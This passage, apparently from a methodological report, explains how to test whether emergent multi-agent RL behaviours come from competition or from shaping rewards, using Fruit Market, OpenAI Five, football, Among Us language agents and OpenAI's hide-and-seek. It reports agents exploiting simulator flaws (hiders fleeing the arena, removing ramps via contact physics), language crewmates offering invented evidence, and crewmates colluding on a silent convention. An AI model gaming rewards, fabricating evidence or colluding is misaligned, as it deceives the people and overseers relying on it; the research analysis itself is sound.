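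The biases seem to help mainly by making agents much more likely to discover that communication increases their task reward. Without the biases, 14 of the 50 pairs still learned to communicate, and those pairs earned almost as much as the successful pairs with the biases. In a second game, the speaker sees one handwritten digit, and the listener sees another and has to name their sum. None of the 50 pairs succeeded without the biases, and all 50 succeeded with both.

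To check that the listener was responding to the messages, Eccles and colleagues replaced them partway through an episode with a constant symbol, the one most strongly associated with a particular tunnel. In the run with the median reward, the listener then took 36 steps on average to reach that tunnel, compared with 101 normally. They found a similar effect in the highest-scoring run. Choosing the median run was sensible, since a run picked for its interesting behaviour would be weak evidence of how the others behaved.

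### How many runs

The Treasure Hunt results also show that a few runs can easily mislead. If agents without biases learn to communicate in 28% of runs, an experimenter who trains three pairs has a 37% chance of seeing none of them learn to. With five pairs, the chance is still 19%.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small groups of runs. It assumes that the reward term makes no difference, so the runs that show the behaviour could have fallen into either group by chance. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If the behaviour appears in all three runs with the term and none of the three without it, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs show it. In two of these, all three fall in the same group, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. With five runs in each group and the same all-or-none result, there are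 252 ways, so p = 2/252, or about 0.008.

| With the term | Without the term | p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.21 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.02 |

With three runs per condition, the p-value can never fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05, however clear the result. With five it can, but only if at most one of the ten runs goes against the pattern. Suppose an experimenter repeats the Treasure Hunt comparison with five runs per condition, and the true rates are 28% without biases and 94% with both. Even with a difference this large, the test would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 46% of the time. With ten runs per condition, this rises to about 81%. Five runs are therefore enough when a term switches a behaviour fully on or off, but ten or more are better when it changes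 how often the behaviour appears.

A finer measure than yes or no helps when results are less clear-cut, but it doesn't remove the limit set by small samples. If every run with the term has more trade than every run without it, there are still only 20 or 252 ways to reshuffle the labels, so the test's p-value is still 0.10 or 0.008.

Averages can also hide differences between runs. The average reward in Treasure Hunt without biases was 12.45, but the 14 successful runs averaged 14.67 and the other 36 averaged about 11.6. A reader who saw only the overall average might think all 50 pairs communicated a little. Plotting each run as a dot avoids this.

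When a behaviour never appears, the useful number is the highest true rate compatible with that result. If a behaviour appears in 45% of runs, the chance that five runs all lack it is 0.55⁵, or 5%. Five runs without the behaviour therefore rule out rates above 45% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. For n such runs, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, none with the behaviour | Highest rate not ruled out |
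|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

These are one-sided limits. The usual two-sided interval is wider, and reaches 52% for five runs.

The sample size in all of these calculations is the number of independently trained populations. Evaluating one trained population for 1,000 episodes describes that population precisely but does not show how the next one will behave.

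Whether 50 runs are practical depends on the environment. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses a simple signalling game in which a receiver has to pick out the object that a sender has seen. A run takes between 10 minutes and two hours, so there is little excuse for using only three seeds in such a game. Single runs are easier to excuse in Fruit Market, where training one population takes about 1.3 million episodes.

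### When a behaviour fails to appear

More runs give a better estimate of how often a particular learning algorithm finds a behaviour in a particular world, but they can't show that agents in that world have no incentive to adopt it. Johanson and colleagues found that agents in the same version of Fruit Market, with the same rewards, learned to trade when trained with V-MPO (published in 2019) but not when trained with A2C (published in 2016).

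The A2C agents had trouble with much more basic things. Only eight of the 16 ever did better than a player that stands still for the whole episode, and two of those eight still averaged well below zero. Because at least half the population wasn't feeding itself, an agent that had learned to harvest fruit would seldom have met anyone to trade with.

If Johanson and colleagues had used only A2C for their hunger experiment, they would have seen no trade with or without the penalty, and could have concluded that hunger was irrelevant. An ablation is informative only if the behaviour appears reliably when nothing is removed. Logging the intermediate steps also helps, because an absence of trade is more informative when agents harvest fruit, carry it and meet each other than when they starve.

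Whether A2C agents trade depends on the version of Fruit Market. In the simpler early versions, they usually traded to some extent, but their trading often dropped to nothing for hundreds of episodes before recovering. An experimenter who examined a single late snapshot could have reported either that the agents traded or that they didn't, so it's better to average over a fixed period, such as the last tenth of training, and to plot the whole curve.

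### Decisions to make before training

The experimenter also has to decide how long to train the agents. In Restricted No Hunger, trade appeared after about 30 million steps, so a run that stopped at 20 million would have counted as a failure. Short pilot runs can show how long the behaviour takes to appear. The final runs should last several times longer than the slowest pilot run took to show it, with the same number of steps in every condition. If no pilot run shows the behaviour, the experimenter has no such guide and can say only that the agents did not learn it within the steps allowed.

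Tuning is a harder problem because identical settings may not treat the conditions equally. If the designer chose the learning rate with a shaping term in place, that rate may suit the shaped agents and handicap the others. Other settings can matter too, as batch size did in hide-and-seek. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the work by Eccles and colleagues thought the baselines seemed a bit too outmatched, and asked whether other optimisation tricks might have helped them.

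A fair comparison tunes each condition separately, trying the same number of settings with the same number of runs per setting. The result with identical settings is also worth reporting, because separate tuning changes more than the reward term. If the behaviour disappears in both comparisons, poor tuning is a much less likely explanation.

Experimenters should select settings by task reward during the search and use new seeds for the final runs. Otherwise, the search itself can produce the apparent result. Suppose agents communicate in 28% of runs regardless of the settings. An experimenter who tries ten settings once each has a 96% chance of seeing communication at least once, and may conclude that the successful setting is special. In ten new runs at that setting, agents would communicate in about three.

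The experimenter should also choose the measure before seeing the final runs. Testing ten independent measures at p = 0.05 each gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive. For Fruit Market, the measure could be "a population trades if its members buy at least a tenth of the fruit they eat, averaged over the last tenth of training". The exact threshold matters less than choosing it beforehand, ideally from the scores of agents that can't perform the behaviour, as in Treasure Hunt.

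Researchers discover many emergent behaviours only because they notice something odd in a video. They can still define a measure at that point, but they need to apply it to new runs, because the runs that suggested the behaviour can't provide an independent test of how often it appears.

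## Testing when full retraining costs too much

Some systems take so long to train that nobody will retrain them for every reward term. One example is OpenAI Five, a team of agents that learned the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training, after which the agents beat the reigning world champions. Training new agents from scratch with the finished code still took two months. The reward function has 20 terms besides the reward for winning. Removing each one in turn, with five seeds each, would take 100 two-month runs, or nearly 17 years if they ran one after another.

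Some tests take less compute than full retraining, but each covers a narrower question. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the agents saved partway through training.

| Test | New training | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score trained agents on the task reward alone | None | Incentive effects | Discovery effects, and alternatives the agents never practised |
| Train one agent against the fixed others | One agent, from its trained state | Incentive effects | Discovery effects, and gains that need several agents to switch |
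| Branch from a checkpoint without the term | The rest of the run | Whether agents need the term from then on | What the term did before the checkpoint |
| Train a smaller replica | Many short runs | Both effects, at small scale | Behaviour that needs the full scale |
| Attribute the behaviour afterwards | Little or none | Which inputs or expected rewards go with the behaviour | What agents would do without the term |

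### What OpenAI Five earned rewards for

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero. These are some of the rewards:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
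| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| One second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty because a kill also brings so much gold and experience that the designers wanted to reduce its total reward. The reward sizes are also misleading on their own, because the rest of the code multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so the barracks are worth 1.3 after half an hour.

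Discounting matters even more. For part of the training, the agents' discount factor gave them a horizon of 180 seconds, so a reward 180 seconds away counted for about 37% of its value. At the start of a 30-minute game, the reward for winning was worth about 0.0002, less than a single unit of gold, so agents learned the opening almost entirely from the shaping terms. By the end of training, the horizon was 840 seconds, and the reward for winning was worth about 0.6 at the start of the same game, or roughly 100 units of gold.

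A further setting, which Berner and colleagues call team spirit, determines how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose a hero can take 100 units of gold, worth 0.6, or leave them to a teammate. Leaving them costs the hero (1 − τ) × 0.6, which is 0.42 at τ = 0.3 and nothing at τ = 1. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, because a low value gives each hero clearer feedback early on.

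As the agents improved, they began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams do. Team spirit had meanwhile removed each hero's incentive to keep gold for itself, so it is an obvious possible cause of teamwork that might otherwise be attributed to competition. Berner and colleagues write that the agents' playstyle "is likely influenced by our shaped reward function".

### Tests on the trained agents

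The first of the three removal tests, rescoring trained agents without the term, takes little compute even for a system like this. The task reward is winning, so an experimenter can stop one team from using the behaviour and count its wins against an unmodified copy. If the behaviour makes no difference to winning, the modified team should win half its games. The teams have to swap sides regularly because the map isn't quite symmetrical. OpenAI Five estimated a 54% chance of winning for one side before either team had picked a hero. About 800 games give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. Berner and colleagues' rating system played 750 games for each new version of the agents, roughly every two hours.

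A fall in the win rate is hard to interpret, though, because the modified heroes have never practised playing without the behaviour and may lose only for that reason. The second test lets one hero practise. The experimenter freezes the other nine, gives the tenth its own copy of the network, and continues to train that copy on the task reward alone. If the tenth hero drops the behaviour and wins more often, the behaviour was not stable under the task reward.

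A second copy should train for equally long on the full reward, as a control. If neither copy drops the behaviour, the experimenter has some evidence that it is stable, but the agents may not have trained long enough to find something better, especially when the only reward comes at the end of a long game.

Changing one hero at a time can also miss a better option for the team. At one stage, OpenAI Five's heroes tended to stay together in one of the three lanes between the bases and fight whoever came along. Berner and colleagues considered this a poor strategy because the team lost the resources of the other lanes. A single hero that left the group might well have done worse, even if the team would have done better by splitting up. An experimenter would have to retrain all five heroes together against frozen opponents to check this.

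Neither test detects a discovery effect. Two hunters who needed a bonus to find the stag still pass both tests easily, because each now earns 4 for the stag instead of 3 for a hare.

### Branching from a checkpoint

An experimenter can also load a checkpoint, remove the term, and let all the agents continue learning. Berner and colleagues used this design to test the discount factor. They took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training separately with several longer horizons and, as a control, with the original one. Longer horizons, up to 6–12 minutes, led to more wins against the starting agent. They started with a skilled agent because they expected only skilled agents to plan that far ahead. The same design works for a reward term and also needs a control branch.

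Branching from a later checkpoint saves more training, but the shaping term has then influenced the agents for longer. Berner and colleagues rated skill on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. Their two-month run reached 210 points after 13 days, 232 after 20 days and 258 after 42. A branch from day 20 saves almost half of the 42 days, compared with less than a third for a branch from day 13.

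Branching from several checkpoints of a run can show when a term mattered. Suppose agents trained without the term fail to develop a behaviour when they start from the day 5 or day 10 checkpoint, but do develop it from day 15. The term's contribution then probably came between days 10 and 15, and the agents no longer needed it after that. This can reveal a discovery effect, provided that the earliest branch starts before the behaviour appears. But branches from one run share a history, so five branches don't count as five seeds.

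A sudden change can also do damage that has little to do with incentives. Berner and colleagues gave the agents control of an action called buyback, which a script had previously handled. The agents used it badly at first, adapted their whole strategy to games in which everyone used it badly, and lost a lot of skill. After that, the researchers introduced such changes in a slowly growing share of games. The same caution applies to removing a reward term.

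### A smaller replica

Of the five tests, only a replica repeats all of training without the reward term. Berner and colleagues ran each of their ablations for about a week, with a batch size (the amount of experience used for each update) one-eighth that of the two-month run. Four identical runs differed by only about 2 points of skill, so fairly small effects were visible.

One replica was trained without any shaping terms and rewarded only for winning and losing. The agents still reached a rating of 155, well above the 100 or so of a hand-written program, though they needed far more experience than agents with shaping. They played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game, so coordinated fighting doesn't need the other 20 terms. This is about as clear as such evidence gets, but it has two limits. First, the version that beat the world champions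 had a rating of 254, so the run isn't evidence about behaviour that appears only at that level. Second, these agents also had a horizon of one hour instead of 180 seconds. They could hardly have learned from a reward at the end of the game without that change, but separating its effects from those of removing shaping would require a run with both shaping and the longer horizon.

The team spirit ablation shows that short replicas can mislead. Agents learned fastest with a team spirit of 0 up to a rating of about 125, but by 150 a value of 0.5 was better. Someone who had stopped at 100 would have concluded that sharing rewards only slows learning.

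A replica should also measure the behaviour in question. Berner and colleagues had added a penalty for being in the wrong part of the map to break up the group of five heroes. When they removed it in a replica, the agents learned roughly as well without it, and they concluded that the penalty may not have been necessary. That conclusion is about skill, and testing whether the penalty made heroes spread out would require a record of where they spent their time.

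### When a search sets the rewards

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, the designers chose the reward terms for simulated football but used a search to set their weights. Thirty-two agents played two-a-side matches in changing teams. Each agent had its own weight and discount factor for each of four rewards: scoring, conceding, running towards the ball, and the ball moving towards the opponents' goal. The search selected agents only on match results. An agent whose expected win rate against another fell below 47% could copy that agent's network and settings, with small random changes.

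The weight on running towards the ball soon fell relative to the other weights. At first the players all chased the ball, but later they spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became much more common. In a separate test, a player has the ball, two opponents stand in front of it and a teammate waits to one side. In 100 attempts per side, agents from early in training completed 0 passes to one side and 31 to the other. Agents from much later in training completed 76 and 56.

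The researchers argue that their shaping rewards would not lead to cooperation by themselves. This is convincing for the reward given for running towards the ball. A player gains by approaching and loses nothing by moving away, so the reward fails the equal-path test and encourages pointless running. The argument is less convincing for the other shaping reward, which the researchers define only by how the ball moves. A player would earn it whenever a teammate kicks the ball forward, so a long forward pass directly rewards both players. A count of long passes among agents trained without the shaping rewards would have been useful. The researchers trained such agents but compared them by goal difference, and found that shaping mainly made early learning much easier.

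The search somewhat strengthens the claim that the passing is emergent. Nobody chose the weights, and a weight survives only if agents that have it win matches, so competition helps explain both the reward and the behaviour. But this selection is loose. A habit that lowers an agent's win rate from 50% to 48% doesn't trigger a replacement, and it can persist because a shaping reward encourages it. The designers also decided which terms the search could use, so it could reduce the reward for chasing the ball but not add one for passing.

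It makes more sense to apply the working definition of emergence both to the goal of the search and to every reward function that agents trained on along the way. Passing was not the goal of the football search, but the reward for moving the ball forward came close to rewarding some passes directly. In the Overcooked search by Urgun and Gungor, cooperation was practically the goal. An experimenter can also rerun the search without a suspect reward term. This takes a lot of compute, but it is the equivalent of an ablation when the weights are not fixed.

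### Attribution after the fact

The football agents estimated separately how much they expected to receive from each reward. Early in a match, the two shaping rewards made up most of the total. Once one team had a clear advantage, the rewards for scoring and conceding did. This suggests that the shaping rewards still mattered in open play at the end of training, so an experimenter could start looking there. The estimates don't show what the players would do without the shaping rewards, because an agent that has learned to avoid a penalty expects to lose almost nothing from it, as with the hunger penalty in Fruit Market.

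More elaborate methods examine what agents respond to. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why simulated prey form herds when they are not rewarded for grouping. Predators gain 1 point of reward for touching prey, and the prey lose 1. The researchers first used SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs, and found that the position of the nearest predator most influenced how prey turn. They then placed an invisible virtual prey at every point of the map and recorded which way it would turn.

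The resulting map suggests that prey head for the line equally far from the two nearest predators, turning in opposite directions on either side of it. Because they all head for the same line, a herd can form even though each animal is only keeping its distance from predators. When the predators moved, the prey briefly left the line, then returned within 30 seconds of the predators stopping.

Mi and colleagues went further than attribution by retraining agents with some inputs hidden. Prey still moved as a group when they couldn't tell which way their neighbours faced, but not when relative positions were hidden. This is causal evidence about inputs, but the study has no matching test for rewards. Its "simple rewards" also include more than collisions. Prey are penalised for using energy, at a rate ten times as high for turning as for accelerating, and the version with walls adds a penalty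 of 0.1 for touching one.

Both penalties could matter. Penalising turns gives prey a reason to keep going straight, which might help a group stay aligned. In the walled arena, the prey swim in circles, which Mi and colleagues explain as a way of avoiding the walls. Their explanation implies that the wall penalty, which looks like part of the arena, may cause the circling. Retraining with that penalty set to zero and the walls left in place would show whether it does, and this simulation is small enough to retrain. Mi and colleagues describe an earlier predator–prey study in which swarming appeared with survival as the only reward. If so, swarming in general doesn't need the penalties, but the circling might.

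### Language models trained together

Researchers now also use multi-agent reinforcement learning on language models, which cost a lot to train. The reward functions for these models contain the same kinds of extra terms as those for game-playing agents. *MAGE* (2026), for example, gives language agents a reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure, a penalty of 0.5 for an invalid action, and a penalty that grows once a response exceeds half the permitted length.

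In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models on puzzles and planning tasks. One model writes a program to solve the problem, and the other checks the result and gives the final answer. The full reward includes many hints. For example, when the pair must find a route across a grid, most of the second model's individual reward comes from moves that lie on a shortest path. To see how much such hints mattered, they trained the pairs again with an "outcome-only" reward. The table shows the share of problems solved by pairs of their larger, 8-billion-parameter model.

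| Task | Before training | Outcome-only reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 16% | 93% | 96% |
| Sudoku | 72% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Route across a grid | 71% | 89% | 93% |

The ablation table in *Stronger-MAS* swaps the untrained scores for Sokoban and Sudoku relative to the main results, whose order this report follows. Either way, the hints made little difference to accuracy, which is good evidence that pairs of this model don't need the hints for these tasks.

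The name "outcome-only" is slightly inaccurate, because each model also earned 1 for a correctly formatted answer, as much as the pair earned for success. The result may not hold for the smaller model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Before training, pairs of that model solved none of the Sokoban puzzles and 10% of the routes. A pair that never solves a puzzle never receives the reward for solving it, so hints could matter much more.

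Zhao and colleagues also read the models' dialogues and report an emergent collaboration in which one model learns to write correct search algorithms while the other provides oversight and corrects the final answer. The ablation measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether pairs trained with the outcome-only reward divided the work in the same way. More fundamentally, the division of labour was already in the prompt, which tells the second model to check the program's output and override it if necessary. Training clearly made the pair better at this, and swapping the two trained models between roles reduced the smaller pair's success on routes from 96% to 6%. For language models, prompts therefore need checking alongside rewards as a possible source of behaviour that looks emergent.

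*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separates its extra terms more finely. The agents play a version of Among Us in which four crewmates try to complete tasks and identify the imposter, a fifth player who is killing them. After someone finds a body, the players discuss and vote. The basic reward is 1 for winning and −1 for losing, plus some reward for tasks. Sarkar and colleagues added two terms. The listening term is part of the loss and trains crewmates to name the true imposter after each message. The speaking term rewards a crewmate for how its message changes the others' beliefs. If a message raises the probability that three crewmates assign to the true imposter from 0.3 to 0.5 each, the speaker receives 0.6, before weighting.

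Crewmates trained with both terms won twice as often as those with only the basic reward. Most of the improvement came from the listening term rather than the speaking reward. The trained crewmates accuse suspects and offer evidence, some of it invented. Sarkar and colleagues call such behaviour emergent, but the speaking term almost directly rewards persuasive accusations of the right player, whether or not the evidence is true. Crewmates trained without the speaking reward also shared their suspicions, which is a more interesting result.

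The researchers also ran, in effect, a branching test. They took crewmates that had learned to identify the imposter through the listening term and continued to train them on the basic reward alone. These crewmates soon voted for everyone with equal probability. Identifying the imposter was still useful, since voting out the imposter wins the game, but the basic reward was too noisy a signal to maintain the skill. One crewmate's vote is only loosely connected to the result, because a team can win despite a wrong vote and lose despite a right one.

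Sarkar and colleagues also tested crewmates against imposters that had trained specifically to beat them. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, so their way of discussing worked on more than naive opponents. However, those imposters trained with a reversed speaking reward as well as the basic reward. A strict test of stability under the task reward would leave out the speaking reward.

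Apart from the rewards, discussion also depended on whether all the crewmates learned together. When they did, they sometimes agreed to stay silent, so only the imposter spoke and everyone voted against the speaker. This won nearly every game until imposters could adapt. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate fixed, so that the others could not rely on a private convention.

### What pretraining adds

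OpenAI Five started from random play and learned by playing against itself, so its teamwork couldn't have come from human text. A language model is pretrained on a huge amount of human text before its first game, and that text may well include people accusing each other in games like Among Us. When such a model accuses a suspect, the behaviour could come from the task, the extra rewards, the prompt or the pretraining text. A reward ablation can't separate the effects of the prompt and the text from those of the task, because every version starts from the same model.

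The remedy is to measure the behaviour in the untrained model too, with the same prompts.

| Untrained | Trained on the task reward | Trained on the full reward | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pretraining or the prompt |
| No | Yes | Yes | Training on the task |
| No | No | Yes | The extra terms, through incentives or discovery |
| Yes | No | Yes | Pretraining, with the extra terms preserving it |

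The English that Sarkar and colleagues' agents speak is an example of the last row. The pretrained model already speaks English before reinforcement learning. The researchers added a penalty for drifting from that model's choice of words, and when they set it too low, the agents began to produce random strings within a few rounds of training. The agents' English therefore comes from pretraining and persists because of the penalty.

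Most behaviours differ in degree between trained and untrained models, so the comparison should measure how often each behaviour occurs. Trained imposters deflect suspicion by accusing someone else. Untrained imposters playing against strong crewmates do this too, though less often, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest that they copy the way the crewmates talk. A baseline in which every player is untrained might not have shown this, because there would have been fewer good accusations to copy. It is therefore worth testing the untrained model both with other untrained players and with trained ones.

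Pretraining also affects which reward terms matter. The effects of these terms varied in 2026 papers on single models. In *STVG-R1*, removing the reward for correct formatting hardly changed training, because the model could already produce the format. In *ATLAS*, removing a similar reward reduced accuracy by 1.3 points from 51.3. Length penalties also had different effects. Without one, responses in *ATLAS* became 43.8% longer but no more accurate, whereas adding one in *Learning to Learn from Context* lowered the score from 24.6 to 20.91. In *TRACE*, rewards for individual turns raised the score on a search task to 34.6, from 30.0 with an outcome-only reward.

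These terms could have a larger effect when several models talk to each other. A length penalty lowers the reward as messages get longer, so agents trained with one may develop an abbreviated style. An observer might mistake this for an efficient language produced by the task. Training a second group without the penalty would test whether the penalty caused the style, and the model's messages before training would show how terse it already was.

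## Judging a published claim: the hide-and-seek experiment

OpenAI's hide-and-seek study is one of the best-known reports of emergent behaviour in multi-agent learning. Baker and colleagues published their rewards and ablations, so a reviewer can check how well the evidence supports each claim.

### The game and its six stages

The arena holds one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms that change between episodes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

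| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers follow | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and climb in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
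| Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Box surfing works because agents can propel themselves without touching the ground, and a box they hold moves with them. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. They tracked the stages in three independent runs by logging how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

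### The claim beside the reward list

According to the paper, "the only supervision given is through the hide-and-seek objective", and the strategies are "solely a result of the autocurriculum induced by multi-agent competition". An autocurriculum is a series of problems that learning agents set each other as they improve. The agents receive more kinds of reward than the first statement suggests.

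| Term | Size | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| All hiders hidden | +1 for hiders, −1 for seekers | Each of the last 144 steps |
| Any hider seen | −1 for hiders, +1 for seekers | Each of the last 144 steps |
| Leaving an 18-metre square | −10 | Once or at every step outside; the paper doesn't specify |
| Preparation phase | 0 | The first 96 steps |

Baker and colleagues disclose the penalty in the same paragraph as the claim. OpenAI's post about the work also mentions the penalty but doesn't give its size. The post drops the word "solely" and attributes the strategies to competition "and the simple dynamics of hide-and-seek", which is more accurate.

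The paper does not specify whether the penalty of 10 for leaving the square applies once or at every step outside, and the difference matters. A hider's reward is 2 higher for a step out of sight than for a step in view. Suppose a hider could stay hidden for the whole episode by leaving. With a single penalty, leaving would increase the total reward of any hider that otherwise expected to be seen for more than five of the 144 scoring steps. With a penalty at every step, a hider would get more reward by staying inside in full view. Only the per-step penalty would reliably keep agents inside, so it is probably the one that applied. The paper also gives every agent zero reward during preparation, which, taken literally, would let hiders leave without penalty for 96 steps. A reviewer should check both points in the code.

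### What happened at the edge

Baker and colleagues list hiders "running away from the environment while shielding themselves with boxes" among the ways agents exploited flaws in the design. According to the technology site Packt Hub's report on OpenAI's post, hiders "in rare cases" learned to take a box and run with it endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a stronger version in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning. In early builds the arena had no limits, and hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they "would always win". The designers then added outer walls and the penalty, after which the agents developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for.

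Both accounts could be true. "Rare" may describe how often training found the trick, and "always" how well it worked once found. The accounts may also refer to different versions of the arena. Neither includes a count of runs, which would help show how much the penalty mattered. If one run in ten ended in endless running, the penalty was a minor repair, but if most did, hiders may have needed the penalty, the walls or both before they would build forts.

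The designers changed the rules after seeing a behaviour they didn't want, so the published game, like rewards tuned by trial and error, was selected partly for the behaviour it produced.

### For and against the penalty

In defence of the claim, the penalty for leaving the arena doesn't reward tool use. A hider can avoid it by building a fort in the middle of the arena or by standing there in the open. The penalty also applies to both teams, and most games have boundaries. Football's throw-in rule, for example, doesn't explain why players learn to dribble. If endless running really was rare, most training runs would probably have led to forts even without the penalty.

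On the other hand, the penalty makes escape, the main alternative to forts, less rewarding. Hiders start with a lead of 96 steps, and on an endless plain the seekers have no obvious way to counter a hider that keeps running behind a box. Under the task reward alone, a perfect escape and a perfect fort both earn 144. Escape has its biggest advantage when hiders have no working fort, both at the start of training and again once seekers learn to use ramps. If hiders learned to escape at either point, they would have no reason to go on to the next stage.

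The edge of the play area may also matter for the later stages, because hiders defend against ramps by locking them there and box surfing begins at one of those locked ramps. If hiders could drag the ramps as far away as they liked, seekers might never get to surf.

But a hider that runs away behind a box is also using a tool, so the claim that competition leads to some kind of tool use depends much less on the penalty than the claim that it leads to forts, ramps and the rest of the sequence.

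### What the ablations removed

Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven versions of the game with different amounts of randomness.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | Six stages |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | Six stages |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | Six stages |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | Four stages |
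| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | Two stages, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | Two stages, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | Two stages |

Two teams compete in every row, yet the number of stages ranges from two to six, so competition alone is not enough to produce the full sequence. The paper's own evidence therefore shows that the word "solely" is wrong. Team size matters only when there are no walls, possibly because a single box can shield a hider from one seeker but not from three looking from different directions.

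The versions with moving shields are the most relevant to the penalty. These hiders ran away behind boxes, much like the hiders that had left the arena. The paper mentions no change to the reward, so the penalty was presumably still in place. If so, the penalty isn't enough to make hiders build forts. None of the seven versions shows whether hiders need it to build them.

Other ablations changed the learning method. Agents still reached ramp defence when the batch size was cut from the standard 64,000 to 32,000, but not at 16,000 or 8,000. The paper describes these runs as never converging, whereas OpenAI's post says, more carefully, that they did not reach that stage in the allotted number of episodes. During training, a separate network that normally sees the whole arena estimates how well each agent will do. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agent could see, agents never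 got past ramp use with the same amount of compute. Agents that each had their own policy network still went through all six stages, but needed more experience.

The experiment also included a simpler layout, the quadrant, with a single room in one corner, where agents went through the first four stages. Agents in this version are also penalised for taking an object outside the environment, so the claim that there are no explicit incentives to interact with objects doesn't hold here. The extra penalty rules out removing ramps as a defence. According to Packt Hub, hiders in the wider project had found that defence, removing ramps from the play area by abusing the simulator's contact physics.

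### The one boundary penalty they did remove

In another game, hiders protected food from seekers in a walled arena. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and boxed them in. Hiders also received a reward penalty of 1 for being too close to a wall, and the designers varied when this penalty applied.

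| Penalty for being near a wall | Experience needed | How the hiders behaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion samples | They trap the seekers, and one hider stays in the trap with them |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion samples | They trap the seekers and get out |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion samples | They stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box |

This is the only boundary penalty that they report removing, and the main behaviour persisted without it. But the food game has solid walls, so hiders had nowhere to run even without the penalty. The result therefore doesn't show that the −10 in the main game was harmless, since hiders there might have run away without it.

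The last row supports the other side. Hiders that lost reward near the walls used a box as a pole to push the seekers from a distance, while hiders without the penalty had no need to. The boundary penalty didn't refer to any object, yet it seems to have made a new kind of tool use worthwhile. The paper doesn't report the number of runs for these variants, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

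### Later versions of the game

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, trained two hiders and one seeker in the quadrant. Their method starts many episodes from situations agents have already visited and can still learn from, such as a hider standing near the box. Agents trained this way reached all four stages with half the experience ordinary self-play needed.

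Their description of the rewards contains only the +1 and −1 and a preparation phase without reward. If that description is complete, agents can reach four stages without a boundary penalty, at least in a layout with a ready-made room. But the environment comes from Baker and colleagues, whose quadrant had penalties for leaving and for taking objects out, and a later user can easily inherit such terms without listing them. The hiders' starting position is also unclear. In the main text they start anywhere in the arena, but in the appendix they start inside the room, where they would have much less to do.

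Chen and colleagues also report that the hiders' average reward per episode was about −20 while they only ran, 30 once they built forts, 25 once the seeker used the ramp, and 40 once they defended against it. A hider that was never seen would earn at least 40, so escaping would gain it roughly 60 in the first stage but only about 15 in the third. If the main game is similar, hiders are most likely to escape before they learn to build forts.

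*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) used flying agents. Hiders earned 0.001 for every frame out of sight, plus a reward for closing a door or window with a movable object. Seekers earned 0.001 for every frame with a hider in view and 1 for crashing into one. The hiders learned to shut themselves in, but they were directly rewarded for it, so the behaviour isn't emergent under the working definition. Training also went through four levels of increasing difficulty. Without these levels, the hiders had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps.

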